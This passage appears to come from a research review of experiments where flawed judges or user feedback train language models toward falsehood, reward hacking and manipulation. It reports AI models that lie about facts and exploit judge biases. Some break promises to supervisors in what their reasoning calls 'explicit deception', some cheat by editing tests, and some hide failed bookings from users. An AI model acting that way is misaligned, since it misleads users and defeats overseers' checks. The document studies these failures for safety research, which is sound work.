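The evidence from this test is anecdotal. The authors found many examples of lying, in models as small as GPT-Neo-1.3B, and thought lying was more common in larger models, but they did not report a rate. Their main example is also muddled. After reading that apples have low potassium, GPT-3.5 said that they have high potassium, which is false. In the second version, the authors changed the passage to say that apples have high potassium, but they also changed the question to ask whether apples have *low* potassium. GPT-3.5 answered no, which agrees with the passage, but then added that apples are not a good source of potassium, which contradicts it.

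Other cases were hard to classify. GPT-3.5 said that bananas are green whether the passage called them yellow or green. The authors examined such cases using scenarios in which the sensible choice depends on the fact in question. Asked what to paint with a girl whose favorite color is yellow, GPT-3.5 suggested an apple over a banana, as if bananas were not yellow. Asked which would add some yellow to a still life, it suggested the banana. The authors interpret the second choice as a sign of lying, but the two choices are equally consistent with GPT-3.5 having no stable belief about bananas. They defend the use of scenarios with a separate test of 12 propositions, in which larger models chose fairly consistently. However, those models had not been through the fruit training, which might well have made them less consistent.

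So the percentages in this experiment measure falsehood, and the case for lying rests on a handful of examples.

### A wrong-answer rule

A policy that had learned only to contradict what it reads about fruit would always pass the changed-passage test without aiming to mislead anyone.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish *tactical* deception, in which an agent acts because of the effect it expects to have on someone's beliefs, from *conditioned* deception, in which it produces a misleading response out of instinct or training. In their example, a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may be trying to fool its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, that suggests a habit. They also think a model fine-tuned to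 give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably carrying out a trained response, regardless of what Alice believes. The fruit-trained policies are very similar, except that the trigger is the question's subject instead of the user's name.

Smith and colleagues also raise the possibility that training leads a model to treat the trigger as changing which answer is right. For a fruit question, the "right" answer would then be whatever contradicts the passage, so even "lying" would be the wrong word for giving it.

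The experiment also gave the policies little opportunity to take the reader into account, because the prompt during reinforcement learning contained a passage and a question but no information about who would read the answer or what that person already believed.

Whether a false answer about potassium comes from habit or strategy matters a great deal to developers, though not to the user who asked. Smith and colleagues argue that developers can measure and reduce habitual misbehavior, such as flattery, with ordinary behavioral tests, whereas a strategic deceiver that understood its situation might try to defeat those tests.

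### The argument for intent and its critics

Hofstätter and colleagues argue informally that models trained to be rated truthful intend to be rated truthful. This argument has a weak step, because the goal of a training procedure need not become a goal of the trained model. Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (September 2026) describes four ways in which researchers read too much into deceptive-looking behavior. He tested them on two current open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, using guessing games, an equipment log and a simulated stock trader. Some of his objections are much stronger than others when applied to the fruit experiment.

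He uses *deferred commitment* to mean the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. When he told the models to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE", then asked which number they had chosen, their answers were spread over all ten options. When the prompt had specified a secret number, they reported it with about 99.9% probability. By the same reasoning, GPT-3.5's insistence that apples are "definitely square" doesn't show what it held true when it first answered. The changed-passage test avoids this problem because it compares only first answers.

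*Selection misattribution* means assuming that a model favored an answer because it produced that answer. Language models usually pick their words partly at random. When the sampling settings allowed false answers to questions about the equipment log, about one answer in five was false, including on questions where the model gave the truth a higher probability. Random sampling could explain an isolated anecdote about bananas, but it can hardly explain a policy that answers falsely 85% of the time.

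The most serious problem for the fruit experiment is *utility misattribution*, the possibility that a model prefers a false answer for reasons unrelated to what it gains by misleading someone. Shkolnikov tested this by varying what the listener knew. His simulated trader had acted on an inside tip, which its manager either already knew about or did not. When she did not know, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen than when she did. The effect depended heavily on wording, and for Gemma it was 59 points with positively phrased questions but 8 with negatively phrased ones. Some current models are therefore sensitive to whether a listener can still be misled, at least in a role-play. Nobody has made this comparison with the fruit models.

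His last category, *emergence misattribution*, covers the claim that a model came up with a deceptive strategy by itself. He compares this to someone reading aloud from a misleading script, which fairly describes a policy that imitated GPT-4's false answers. But the objection is weaker against the experiment's main claim. If the question is whether a biased judge can teach a policy to lie, finding that the lie came from training supports the claim.

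Soon afterwards, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more direct test of intent. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome in some other way would remove its reason for acting as it did. For example, when a user tells GPT-4 that he may be having a heart attack and asks about aspirin, GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help. If he adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin instead. By this test, GPT-4 intended to get him an ambulance in its first answer.

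The prompt for the fruit models could state that the user is already convinced that apples are high in potassium. A policy that makes this false claim to create the belief would then have no reason to make it. If it still does, a fixed rule is the better explanation.

The test can also wrongly indicate intent. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied a simplified version to multiple-choice questions, and they caution that answers give only a narrow view of a model's beliefs. An unchanged answer from a fruit model would therefore be good evidence of a rule, but a changed answer would be weaker evidence of intent.

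### How unusual the planted error is

The judge's error about fruit is easy to learn because it covers a whole subject, is always in the same direction, and has a trigger that any language model can recognize. The policy needs to detect that a question is about fruit and contradict the passage.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) gives some reason to think that this consistency matters. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, his 86-million-parameter model gave it 59%, so training had partly filtered them out. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, the correct solution got between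 43.5% and 48.8% across four model sizes. He attributes the shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. Models did favor the truth over one other false rule, so consistency isn't the only factor. These models were learning to predict text and had no judge, but the result fits what Li and colleagues found in a tiny network, where wrong answers accepted on a single problem died out. If human raters mostly make scattered mistakes, the fruit experiment exaggerates how readily a policy would learn them.

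The fruit error is also unusual because the prompt contains the truth, so a policy that can read the passage can always tell which answer is true. Raters are more likely to go wrong where the truth is hard to establish, and there the policy may not know it either. Training could then teach the policy a falsehood it has no reason to doubt, and repeating it would not be lying. Fruit questions also made up at least a quarter of the data in every biased run, whereas experiments with mixed feedback use much smaller shares.

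The paper's stated gold standard for truthfulness is human evaluation, but its percentages come from the clean judge, a small model much weaker than GPT-3.5, whose answers it graded. The clean judge also shares its base model and non-fruit training labels with the biased judge, so the two probably make many of the same mistakes. If a policy exploited one of these shared mistakes, both judges would rate its answers as truthful.

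The researchers found that many of the test questions resembled the training questions, so they wrote a new test set. One of them checked 100 true and 100 false examples from it. The labels were right for 95% of the true examples and 98% of the false ones, but 17% of the false examples were ambiguous. These problems don't undermine a result as extreme as 13% truthfulness, but they make small differences between models hard to trust.

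### Related experiments on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the fruit experiment with a current model. The closest work is *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3.6-27B by imitation, without a judge, on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, at five levels of wrongness. On open questions, the trained models gave answers about as wrong as the ones they had learned from. When choosing between a true answer and a false one, they still assigned the true one more probability. This is firmer evidence than the fruit anecdotes that a model can state falsehoods without losing its knowledge of the truth. But a second measure of belief conflicts with this result. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects signs of truth in a model's internal activity, and it became worse at separating the training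 answers from the truth as those answers became more wrong.

As in the fruit experiment, the effects spread beyond the training subject, this time to the model's conduct. When the subject was mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the conflict between what a model asserts and what it still represents as true causes this. In a second experiment, they trained models on one false fact at a time. For 11 of 12 facts, the model was less misaligned when the training data described a coherent world in which the fact was true than when the data merely asserted it.

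If they are right, a blatant error like square apples should spread further than the plausible errors that raters let through. But Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly more misaligned after training on subtly wrong advice than after training on absurdly wrong advice. Part of that gap may come from their grading, which excluded absurd answers as incoherent, because models trained on absurd advice gave more of them.

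*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* gives newer evidence on model size. It describes a preference-training method in which a lie detector picks out answers for more expensive reviewers to check. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in models with 1 billion parameters to 14% in models with 405 billion. In the fruit experiment, larger models told more targeted falsehoods, but nothing checked the judge during training.

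## Planted preferences: a known bonus added to an AI judge

Wang and colleagues planted a preference in their AI judge, rather than a factual error like the one in the fruit experiment. They added a bonus that rewarded a feature of style whether or not the answer was any good. They released the system, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), in June 2026.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each answer from 0 to 1 against written criteria and decided whether it had earned the bonus, α = 0.5. With the bonus, a mediocre answer scored at 0.4 could beat a good one scored at 0.85. The four features were certain words, phrases that bless or reassure the reader, self-praise, and a rigid three-part format. Wang and colleagues tried each feature on two tasks: following detailed instructions and answering health questions. They did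 one run per combination and trained with GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

### Dating the start of exploitation

Under their rule, exploitation begins at the first step where the biased score exceeds the ordinary score by some minimum on average and the feature appears in some minimum share of the top-scoring answers. The two scores differ only by the bonus, so an average gap of 0.10 means that one answer in five receives the bonus. Because any particular minimum would be arbitrary, they used three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15, 20, 25 and 30%). They took the most common starting step among the 12 combinations as the onset and reported the full range.

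| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Blessing tone | None | – | – |
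| Health | Three-part format | None | – | – |

Wang and colleagues suspect that the last two features were too rare on those tasks for the policy to learn them before training ended, but they did not test this by training longer.

### Why some biases come first

The odds ratio in the table is their main explanation for the timing. It covers the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and compares how often the feature appeared in successful answers (those with an ordinary score above 0.5) and in unsuccessful ones. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful answers. Training then reinforces it along with everything else in those answers, and the bonus only has to speed this up. A feature that is more common in unsuccessful answers doesn't get this reinforcement.

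Within each task, the features with higher odds ratios were exploited sooner. But three runs would fall into that order by chance one time in six, and the runs on both tasks would do so one time in 36. Self-praise also came last on both tasks, so the six runs are not six independent tests.

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with α at 0.3 and 1.0, and they report that the relationship held at every size of bonus. Their figures don't support this when the two settings are compared. The policy always exploited the word bonus on health questions before the format bonus on instructions, so the word bonus should have had the higher odds ratio. It did in only one of six comparisons, at α = 0.5 over the first 60 steps (0.91 against 0.86). It had the lower ratio at the other two sizes over the same steps, and at all three sizes over the first 30 steps.

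How often the policy produces the feature to begin with is a simpler factor, and it may matter more. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using flaws that judges already had. AI judges that check mathematics answers sometimes accept empty or meaningless responses as correct. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted 14 kinds of these responses, and how often a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced each kind before reinforcement learning. They multiplied the two rates to get a flaw's *exposure*. For example, a kind of response that makes up 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns more rewards than one that makes up 1% and fools it 90% of the time.

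Twelve of their main runs ended in exploitation, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right flaw in only six runs, and the policy's starting rate alone in two. Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. With twice the exposure, it took roughly half as many steps.

This is good evidence about which flaw comes first, but weaker evidence that any flaw gets exploited in practice. The judges' errors were natural, but the policy hardly ever produced these responses on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them by fine-tuning. Three comparison runs without planted responses showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

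In CHERRL, the model receives the bonus nearly every time the feature appears, so its exposure to the bonus depends on how often the feature appears at the start of training. An odds ratio doesn't measure that starting rate, since a feature can be strongly associated with success and still be very rare. Differences in the starting rate could therefore explain some of the onsets.

Lyu and colleagues also found that exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO gives a success much more weight when most other answers in the group fail, and an accepted exploit counts as a success. Each accepted exploit moved the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones. If the same is true of open-ended questions, a policy would learn to fool its judge soonest on subjects where it seldom earns a good score honestly.

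### How fast exploitation spreads

Once exploitation had started in CHERRL, the feature's rate usually grew by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The three-part format spread more slowly, which Wang and colleagues think is because it is hard to write. When they asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the words every time, the blessing tone 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. Their explanation is sensible, but it rests on a single slow run.

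The α test adds less support than it seems to. At all three bonus sizes, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that difficulty determines how fast it spreads. But the format also reached 20% at almost the same step each time (171, 171 and 169), which is odd if the bonus was causing the spread. Perhaps it was spreading for some other reason, such as the ordinary judge already favoring it. Its rate in a run with no bonus would help settle this. On the health task, the words reached 20% sooner as the bonus grew (steps 139, 93 and 80), which is closer to what one would expect.

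The dated onset of the format moved earlier with a larger bonus, from step 316 to 301 to 262. The dating rule probably caused this shift, because each use of the format widens the gap between the scores more when α is larger.

### What the policy lost

On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the policy scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training with no bonus. It scored 27.3 after training with a bonus for words or format, and 23.7 after training with a bonus for self-praise. The policy trained with the self-praise bonus also did worse on health questions than it had before training.

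The damage did not show up on every test. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by an AI judge, the self-praise policy from the instruction task scored higher than the policy trained without a bonus (10.5 versus 8.5). Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may share some of the preferences that the policy had learned to satisfy.

Self-praise is also the closest that CHERRL gets to falsehood. The policy learned to append remarks saying that its answer met the user's needs, which are false if the answer didn't. Wang and colleagues did not check how often that was the case. Some indirect evidence comes from early in training, when the odds of success for self-praising answers were only about half those for other answers. Even a high rate of false praise would not establish lying, though, because a policy can attach the same sentence to every answer.

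Because the experimenters know when exploitation began, they can also test ways of detecting it. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searches training logs without access to the bonus. It dated the onset within the reference range in four of the six exploited runs and missed by five or six steps in the other two. Simpler monitors, which looked at fixed steps one at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six. A detector that doesn't need to know the error in advance might also work in production. However, the comparison covered only runs in which exploitation had occurred, so it can't show the false alarm rate. The agent also labeled one of the word exploits as "length inflation", which could lead a developer to fix the wrong problem.

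### A preference that no rater holds

A policy can pick up a bias in preference training even if the judge doesn't have it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) planted a bias without altering the judge. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that its helpful, safe answers tended to contain a particular irrelevant word, while its unhelpful or harmful ones did not. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices.

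The judge had good reason for its choices, but the comparisons recorded only which answer won, and the reward model learned to reward the word as well as quality. In pairs of answers with similar content, it scored the one with the word higher 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%, while best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. The answers also got better, so a developer tracking only quality would have considered the run a success.

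Several controls support this account. In matched pairs, GPT-4.1 preferred the version without the word 79% of the time, so it did not favor the word for its own sake. The size of the effect also depended on how strongly the word correlated with answer quality. When answers with the word were only slightly better, best-of-16 raised the word's rate from 11% to 33%. When answers with and without the word were about equally good, the rate didn't rise, as the covariance condition implies.

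Hahm and colleagues also asked 20 people to choose the best and worst of four answers to each prompt. In 36.05% of cases, the best answer had the word and the worst did not, while in 1.31% the reverse was true, so human choices produce the same lopsided data. This doesn't show that the participants were indifferent to the word, because only the AI judges saw matched pairs, but the difference in quality was so large that there is little need to suppose they cared about it.

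In matched pairs, four existing reward models that had no part in the experiment all tended to give lower scores to answers containing the word. Yet when they selected among the policy's own answers, the word became more common because it tended to appear in the better ones. A judge can therefore pass a test for a bias and still amplify it, so auditors have to examine the judge together with the policy it will train, as with exposure.

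To separate the two routes, the researchers took models without the planted correlation and trained them against reward models fitted to the skewed comparisons. The word still became more common, but by much less, rising from 10% to 21% of answers in one model and from 11% to 15% in another. In another test, the word became more common even when only 5% of the comparisons paired a winning answer containing it with a losing answer without it.

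The usual remedies that limited use of the word also limited the gains in quality. With two reward models designed to resist hacking, the trained policies used the word in 59% and 67% of answers, but beat the starting policy only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third design, the policy won over 90% of the time but used the word in every answer. Collecting new comparisons from the improved policy limited the word's use only in the fifth round, and it also slowed the gains in quality.

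Best-of-N also amplified nine other planted habits, including promoting a brand, political propaganda and arguing against being switched off. None of these tests truthfulness, but the same mechanism could apply to it. If a model's most fluent and detailed answers also contained more invented details than its clumsy ones, raters who didn't check facts would reinforce the inventions even if they had no preference for falsehood. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such correlations arise in ordinary training. The correlation they planted was unusually strong, with harmful advice on one side and good advice on the other.

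### How the planted bonus compares with a production judge

CHERRL is closer to current practice than the fruit experiment in one respect, because developers do use language models with written criteria as judges. A bias toward particular words is also plausible, since one of OpenAI's rewards favored words for creatures, but the added bonus is much less realistic.

The biggest problem is the size of the bonus. Half the scale is a very large reward for a stock phrase, and even the smallest bonus Wang and colleagues tried was 0.3. A production judge might overrate such a phrase by only a few hundredths, and at that size a run of ordinary length might show no exploitation.

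The bonus is also the same for every answer that has the feature. With a real judge, the effect of self-praise on the score probably depends on the rest of the answer, and may turn negative when the praise is repeated or plainly undeserved. Such a judge would limit how much self-praise a policy could use, but it would also reward the policy for making the praise believable, which CHERRL's policy had no reason to learn.

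Real judges have many flaws at once, and developers fix the ones they notice. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first and trained again from the same starting point. Exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later, with a different flaw. In several other runs, one exploit replaced another partway through, and the judge always accepted the new exploit more often than the old one. An experiment with a single permanent bonus can't show either pattern, so it probably makes both exploitation and fixing it look simpler than they are.

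Finally, a rewarded phrase fits into almost any answer, true or false, and adding it requires no knowledge of the subject. To exploit a judge's factual mistake, the policy has to produce a false claim about the specific subject, often one that contradicts what it learned in earlier training. CHERRL's onsets and growth rates therefore shouldn't be used to estimate when or how fast a policy learns to make false claims.

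### What knowledge of the judge changes

The policies described so far produced a rewarded feature by chance and then produced it more often. A policy trained on text about its judge could instead seek out rewarded features. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) studied such a model, and *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B.

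The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes these as false beliefs given to the model, not known faults of real reward models. Preference training then favored answers that exploited the biases, except for five that the researchers held out. Afterwards the model also exploited those five more often, although no judge had rewarded it for doing so.

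Training by imitation alone did not have this effect and made the model exploit the held-out biases less. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filtering caused this, since it may have left in some examples where a held-out bias applied but the answer did not reflect it. Imitating those examples would have taught the model to ignore the bias too. They also tested whether the model would act on a new bias described in a news article. Over training, Anthropic's original model, a version of Claude Haiku, had become 11 percentage points more responsive to preferences attributed to reward models than to those attributed to other people. The Llama model showed little change.

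Many of the favored answers came from a model instructed to maximize its reward score, so the study doesn't show that a policy would adopt this strategy unprompted. It does show that the strategy can extend to new cases once a policy has it, which weakens predictions based on the judge alone. For instance, exposure depends on how often a policy happens to produce a response, but a policy that has learned about a bias can produce the response deliberately the first time the bias applies. If what it learned is wrong, it will try to exploit errors the judge doesn't have, and no audit of the judge would reveal them.

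In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) used a similar method to measure honesty in a production model. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each snapshot on documents with opposite claims. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the two preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool in a coding task that it could complete only with that tool.

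| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief changed the odds about twofold early in training and nearly seventyfold late in training. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. In one example of its reasoning that the researchers selected, the late snapshot planned to break the promise before making it and called this "explicit deception". That is much closer to a lie, as opposed to a mere falsehood, than anything in CHERRL.

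The late snapshot was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before fine-tuning on any documents. Believing that the grader wanted the task finished therefore changed little, and the large gap comes from the sharp drop in promise-breaking when the snapshot believed that the grader wanted honesty. Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, and fine-tuning on the documents could have changed more than the intended beliefs. The model also had no safety training, so the percentages don't show how often the released o3 broke promises.

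They then applied the method to two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. This time the documents concerned a harmless choice of coding style. Beliefs about which style the grader preferred shifted gpt-oss-120b's style by an average of 33 percentage points before it was trained to cheat and 86 points afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15. Learning one exploit had apparently made both models more responsive to graders in general. Wang and colleagues measured only whether their policy used the feature that earned the bonus, so they would have missed this kind of change.

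## Mixed feedback: when only some users or some data reward deception

In the fruit experiment and in CHERRL, the judge rewarded the same mistake nearly every time it appeared. Developers, however, collect feedback from many people on many kinds of task, and most of it may favor honest answers. This good feedback sometimes outweighs the bad.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose that deceiving a user earns a reward of +1 from 2% of users and −0.2 from the other 98%, while an honest answer earns 0. A policy that deceives everyone averages

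$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times (-0.2) = -0.176$$

per conversation, so training should push it toward honesty. A policy that deceives only the 2% averages +0.02, which beats honesty. Dilution therefore protects only if the policy cannot tell the two groups apart.

The policy can benefit from deception without knowing for certain which users will reward it. With these rewards, deceiving a user increases expected reward whenever the chance that this user will reward it is above one in six. If 2% of users reward deception, the policy needs a clue that is at least 9.8 times as common among them as among everyone else. A turn of phrase that appears in 30% of their messages and 2% of other people's would be enough.

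The reweighting formula supports the same conclusion. If the prompt reveals what kind of user is asking, how common that kind is doesn't affect the optimal policy. It can still matter in a real training run, because the data must include enough of these users for the policy to learn from them, and because the policy uses the same parameters for everyone.

### Four settings with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a policy would learn this kind of targeting. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained for safety. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and a second language model was told to rate its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth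 as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the policy on these with KTO, a method that learns from single ratings instead of comparisons, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user feels an urge to gamble, smoke, steal or the like | To encourage it |
| Booking assistant | The booking tool fails, and only the assistant sees the error | To hide the failure |
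| Action advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | The question reveals the user's politics | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Williams and colleagues first simulated only "gameable" users, whose feedback the policy could exploit. Before training, the policy showed almost no harmful behavior except in some of its action advice, but it learned the harmful behaviors within a few rounds. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

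The booking assistant comes closest to deception in the strict sense, because it learned to tell users that their bookings had gone through even though an error message in its context showed that they hadn't. Sometimes it acted as if it had never tried to book, or asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers gave the trained policy a private scratchpad, it stopped inventing bookings and instead left out the failure. One plan it wrote there was to be helpful "without mentioning the error".

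However, the result depended heavily on the researchers' prompts. They told the rating model that the user "doesn't like errors", and they told the assistant that users would not know about an error unless it disclosed one. The researchers therefore planted the feedback, though less directly than with a flipped label or a fixed bonus, and the assistant's prompt hinted at how to exploit it.

### When 2% of users are gameable

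The researchers then mixed gameable users with others in the therapy setting. They instructed the rating model that a gameable user with a spending problem wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, while other users wanted to be told not to. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. According to the researchers' blog post, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, gameable users received almost the same amount of harmful behavior whatever their share of the user population. The researchers suggest that the absolute number of examples matters more than the fraction, just as a language model can learn about Paris without Paris making up 5% of its training data.

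The selection step may also have amplified the influence of the 2% of users who were gameable. Only 6.25% of conversations become thumbs-up examples. If the researchers ranked all the conversations together, as their pseudocode does, and the gameable users' conversations all ranked highest, then 2% of users would supply 32% of the positive examples. Real pipelines can concentrate rare feedback too. In the data for Meta's heart model, Han and colleagues raised the share of messages with a heart about a hundredfold, to 10%.

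Encouraging someone to gamble is harmful, but it can be done without saying anything false. The researchers tested the 2% mixture only in the therapy setting, and the policy that lied about bookings learned from users who all disliked errors, so the experiment did not train a policy to lie to 2% of users and be honest with the rest.

A policy trained with 10% gameable users provides some evidence about motives. Given a scratchpad, it planned good advice for one version of a user and harmful advice for another version who differed only in character traits. It almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good, but in rare cases it wrote of exploiting the user's vulnerability. Williams and colleagues interpret this cautiously, since written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer and their scratchpad instructions repeatedly asked for deeper motives.

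### The cue is planted too

The weak point of the 2% result is that the policy could recognize its targets from notes that almost stated which users would reward bad advice. Each therapy conversation began with these notes, which included user traits written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The traits implied that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and easy to convince, and that other users were independent.

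Williams and colleagues saw this problem and ran four variations, all with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users.

- **Favorite color.** The notes no longer mentioned gullibility, but gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy learned the harmful behavior faster than before.
- **Easy, without notes.** The user's message made it fairly clear what the user wanted to hear. The policy again learned faster.
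- **Hard, without notes.** The messages were difficult to tell apart. The policy struggled when it had one turn but had no trouble with two.
- **Identical openings.** Only the later conversation could distinguish the users. The policy behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

The color result shows that the cue can be arbitrary, but color predicted the feedback perfectly, and half of the users were gameable. Real cues will usually be weaker and gameable users rarer. In the last variation, the policy was 3.75 times as likely to behave harmfully toward a gameable user as toward other users, short of the 9.8 times that the 2% example requires. With the rewards from that example, its harmful behavior would lose reward on average (0.02 × 0.75 − 0.98 × 0.20 × 0.2, or about −0.024). A policy trained at 2% might learn to wait for stronger evidence.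 Williams and colleagues expect the percentages to change with the mix of users, but they did not test any of the four variations at 2%.

Measuring harm is also a problem. GPT-4o-mini, which graded the harm, counted encouraging someone to overeat or overspend as harmful only when shown that the user was gullible. The researchers estimate that this capped the measured harm at about 85% when they removed the trait.

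Williams and colleagues defend the setup's realism by arguing that it need only hold for a minority of users. Some people like answers that validate them, and some rate a reply before its consequences appear. Users often cannot see what the chatbot has done, and a few may reward bad behavior on purpose. The researchers concede that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic, as is advice in which the harmful choice turns out well. They say they aimed to show that bad behavior can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it does.

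This is a reasonable defense of the feedback, but it doesn't establish that production data contains a usable cue. For the booking assistant, the error message is a perfect cue. If the tool failed in one conversation out of a thousand, the policy could still hide the failure in that one and be honest in the other 999. Late feedback might protect users here. Someone who arrives at the airport without a ticket will presumably complain, though this helps only if the training data extends that far.

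### End users and paid annotators

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. An AI classifier detected these signs in the text, so a policy could probably detect them too. Vulnerable people are not necessarily gameable. But if one in 300 users rewarded deception, with the same payoffs as before, a clue would need to be about 60 times as common among them as among other users.

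The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average in conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, and in those where the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted on the chatbot's advice against their own judgment, so users can evidently give low ratings when they notice a harm. These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer, but they support the claim that some real feedback favors distortion.

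Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. They then used best-of-N sampling, in which a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best of up to 32 answers to each prompt. This selection did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The prompts were artificial and the grader was noisy, so this is not a clean comparison with the thumbs data, but the result suggests that the lean in users' ratings does not necessarily carry over to the judge used in training.

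OpenAI trained a 2025 update of GPT-4o partly on end users' ratings. Williams and colleagues think that paid annotators are harder to game, because the policy usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer and so can use only tricks that work on annotators on average. In the example above, if 2% of annotators reward deception and the policy can't identify them, deception earns an average reward of −0.176. Annotators who chat with the model before rating it, as some of Anthropic's did in 2022, are an exception because the conversation reveals something about them.

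This protection covers differences between annotators, but not between subjects. If most annotators make the same mistake about tax law, the policy doesn't need any information about who they are, because the subject is clear from the question. The fruit judge's blind spot was also specific to a subject.

### Safety data as a remedy

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harmful behavior by mixing two public datasets of safety preferences, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, into every round of training. This had little effect, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total.

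One possible reason is that the safety labels are unreliable. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. If those errors were random, the wrong labels would cancel most of the right ones and leave 22% of the signal (61% minus 39%). But the 39% estimate comes from an algorithm that flags suspicious labels, and people can reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better. PKU-SafeRLHF did not help much more, either.

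The dilution arithmetic suggests a simpler explanation. A typical safety example doesn't look like a conversation with a therapy app, so a policy can learn to refuse in one and encourage in the other. If so, fixing the problem requires examples from the kinds of conversations where the bad feedback occurs, and those conversations have to be identified first.

Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before training. They tried a short prompt, a long list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cutoff, and using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and filtering failed in two ways.

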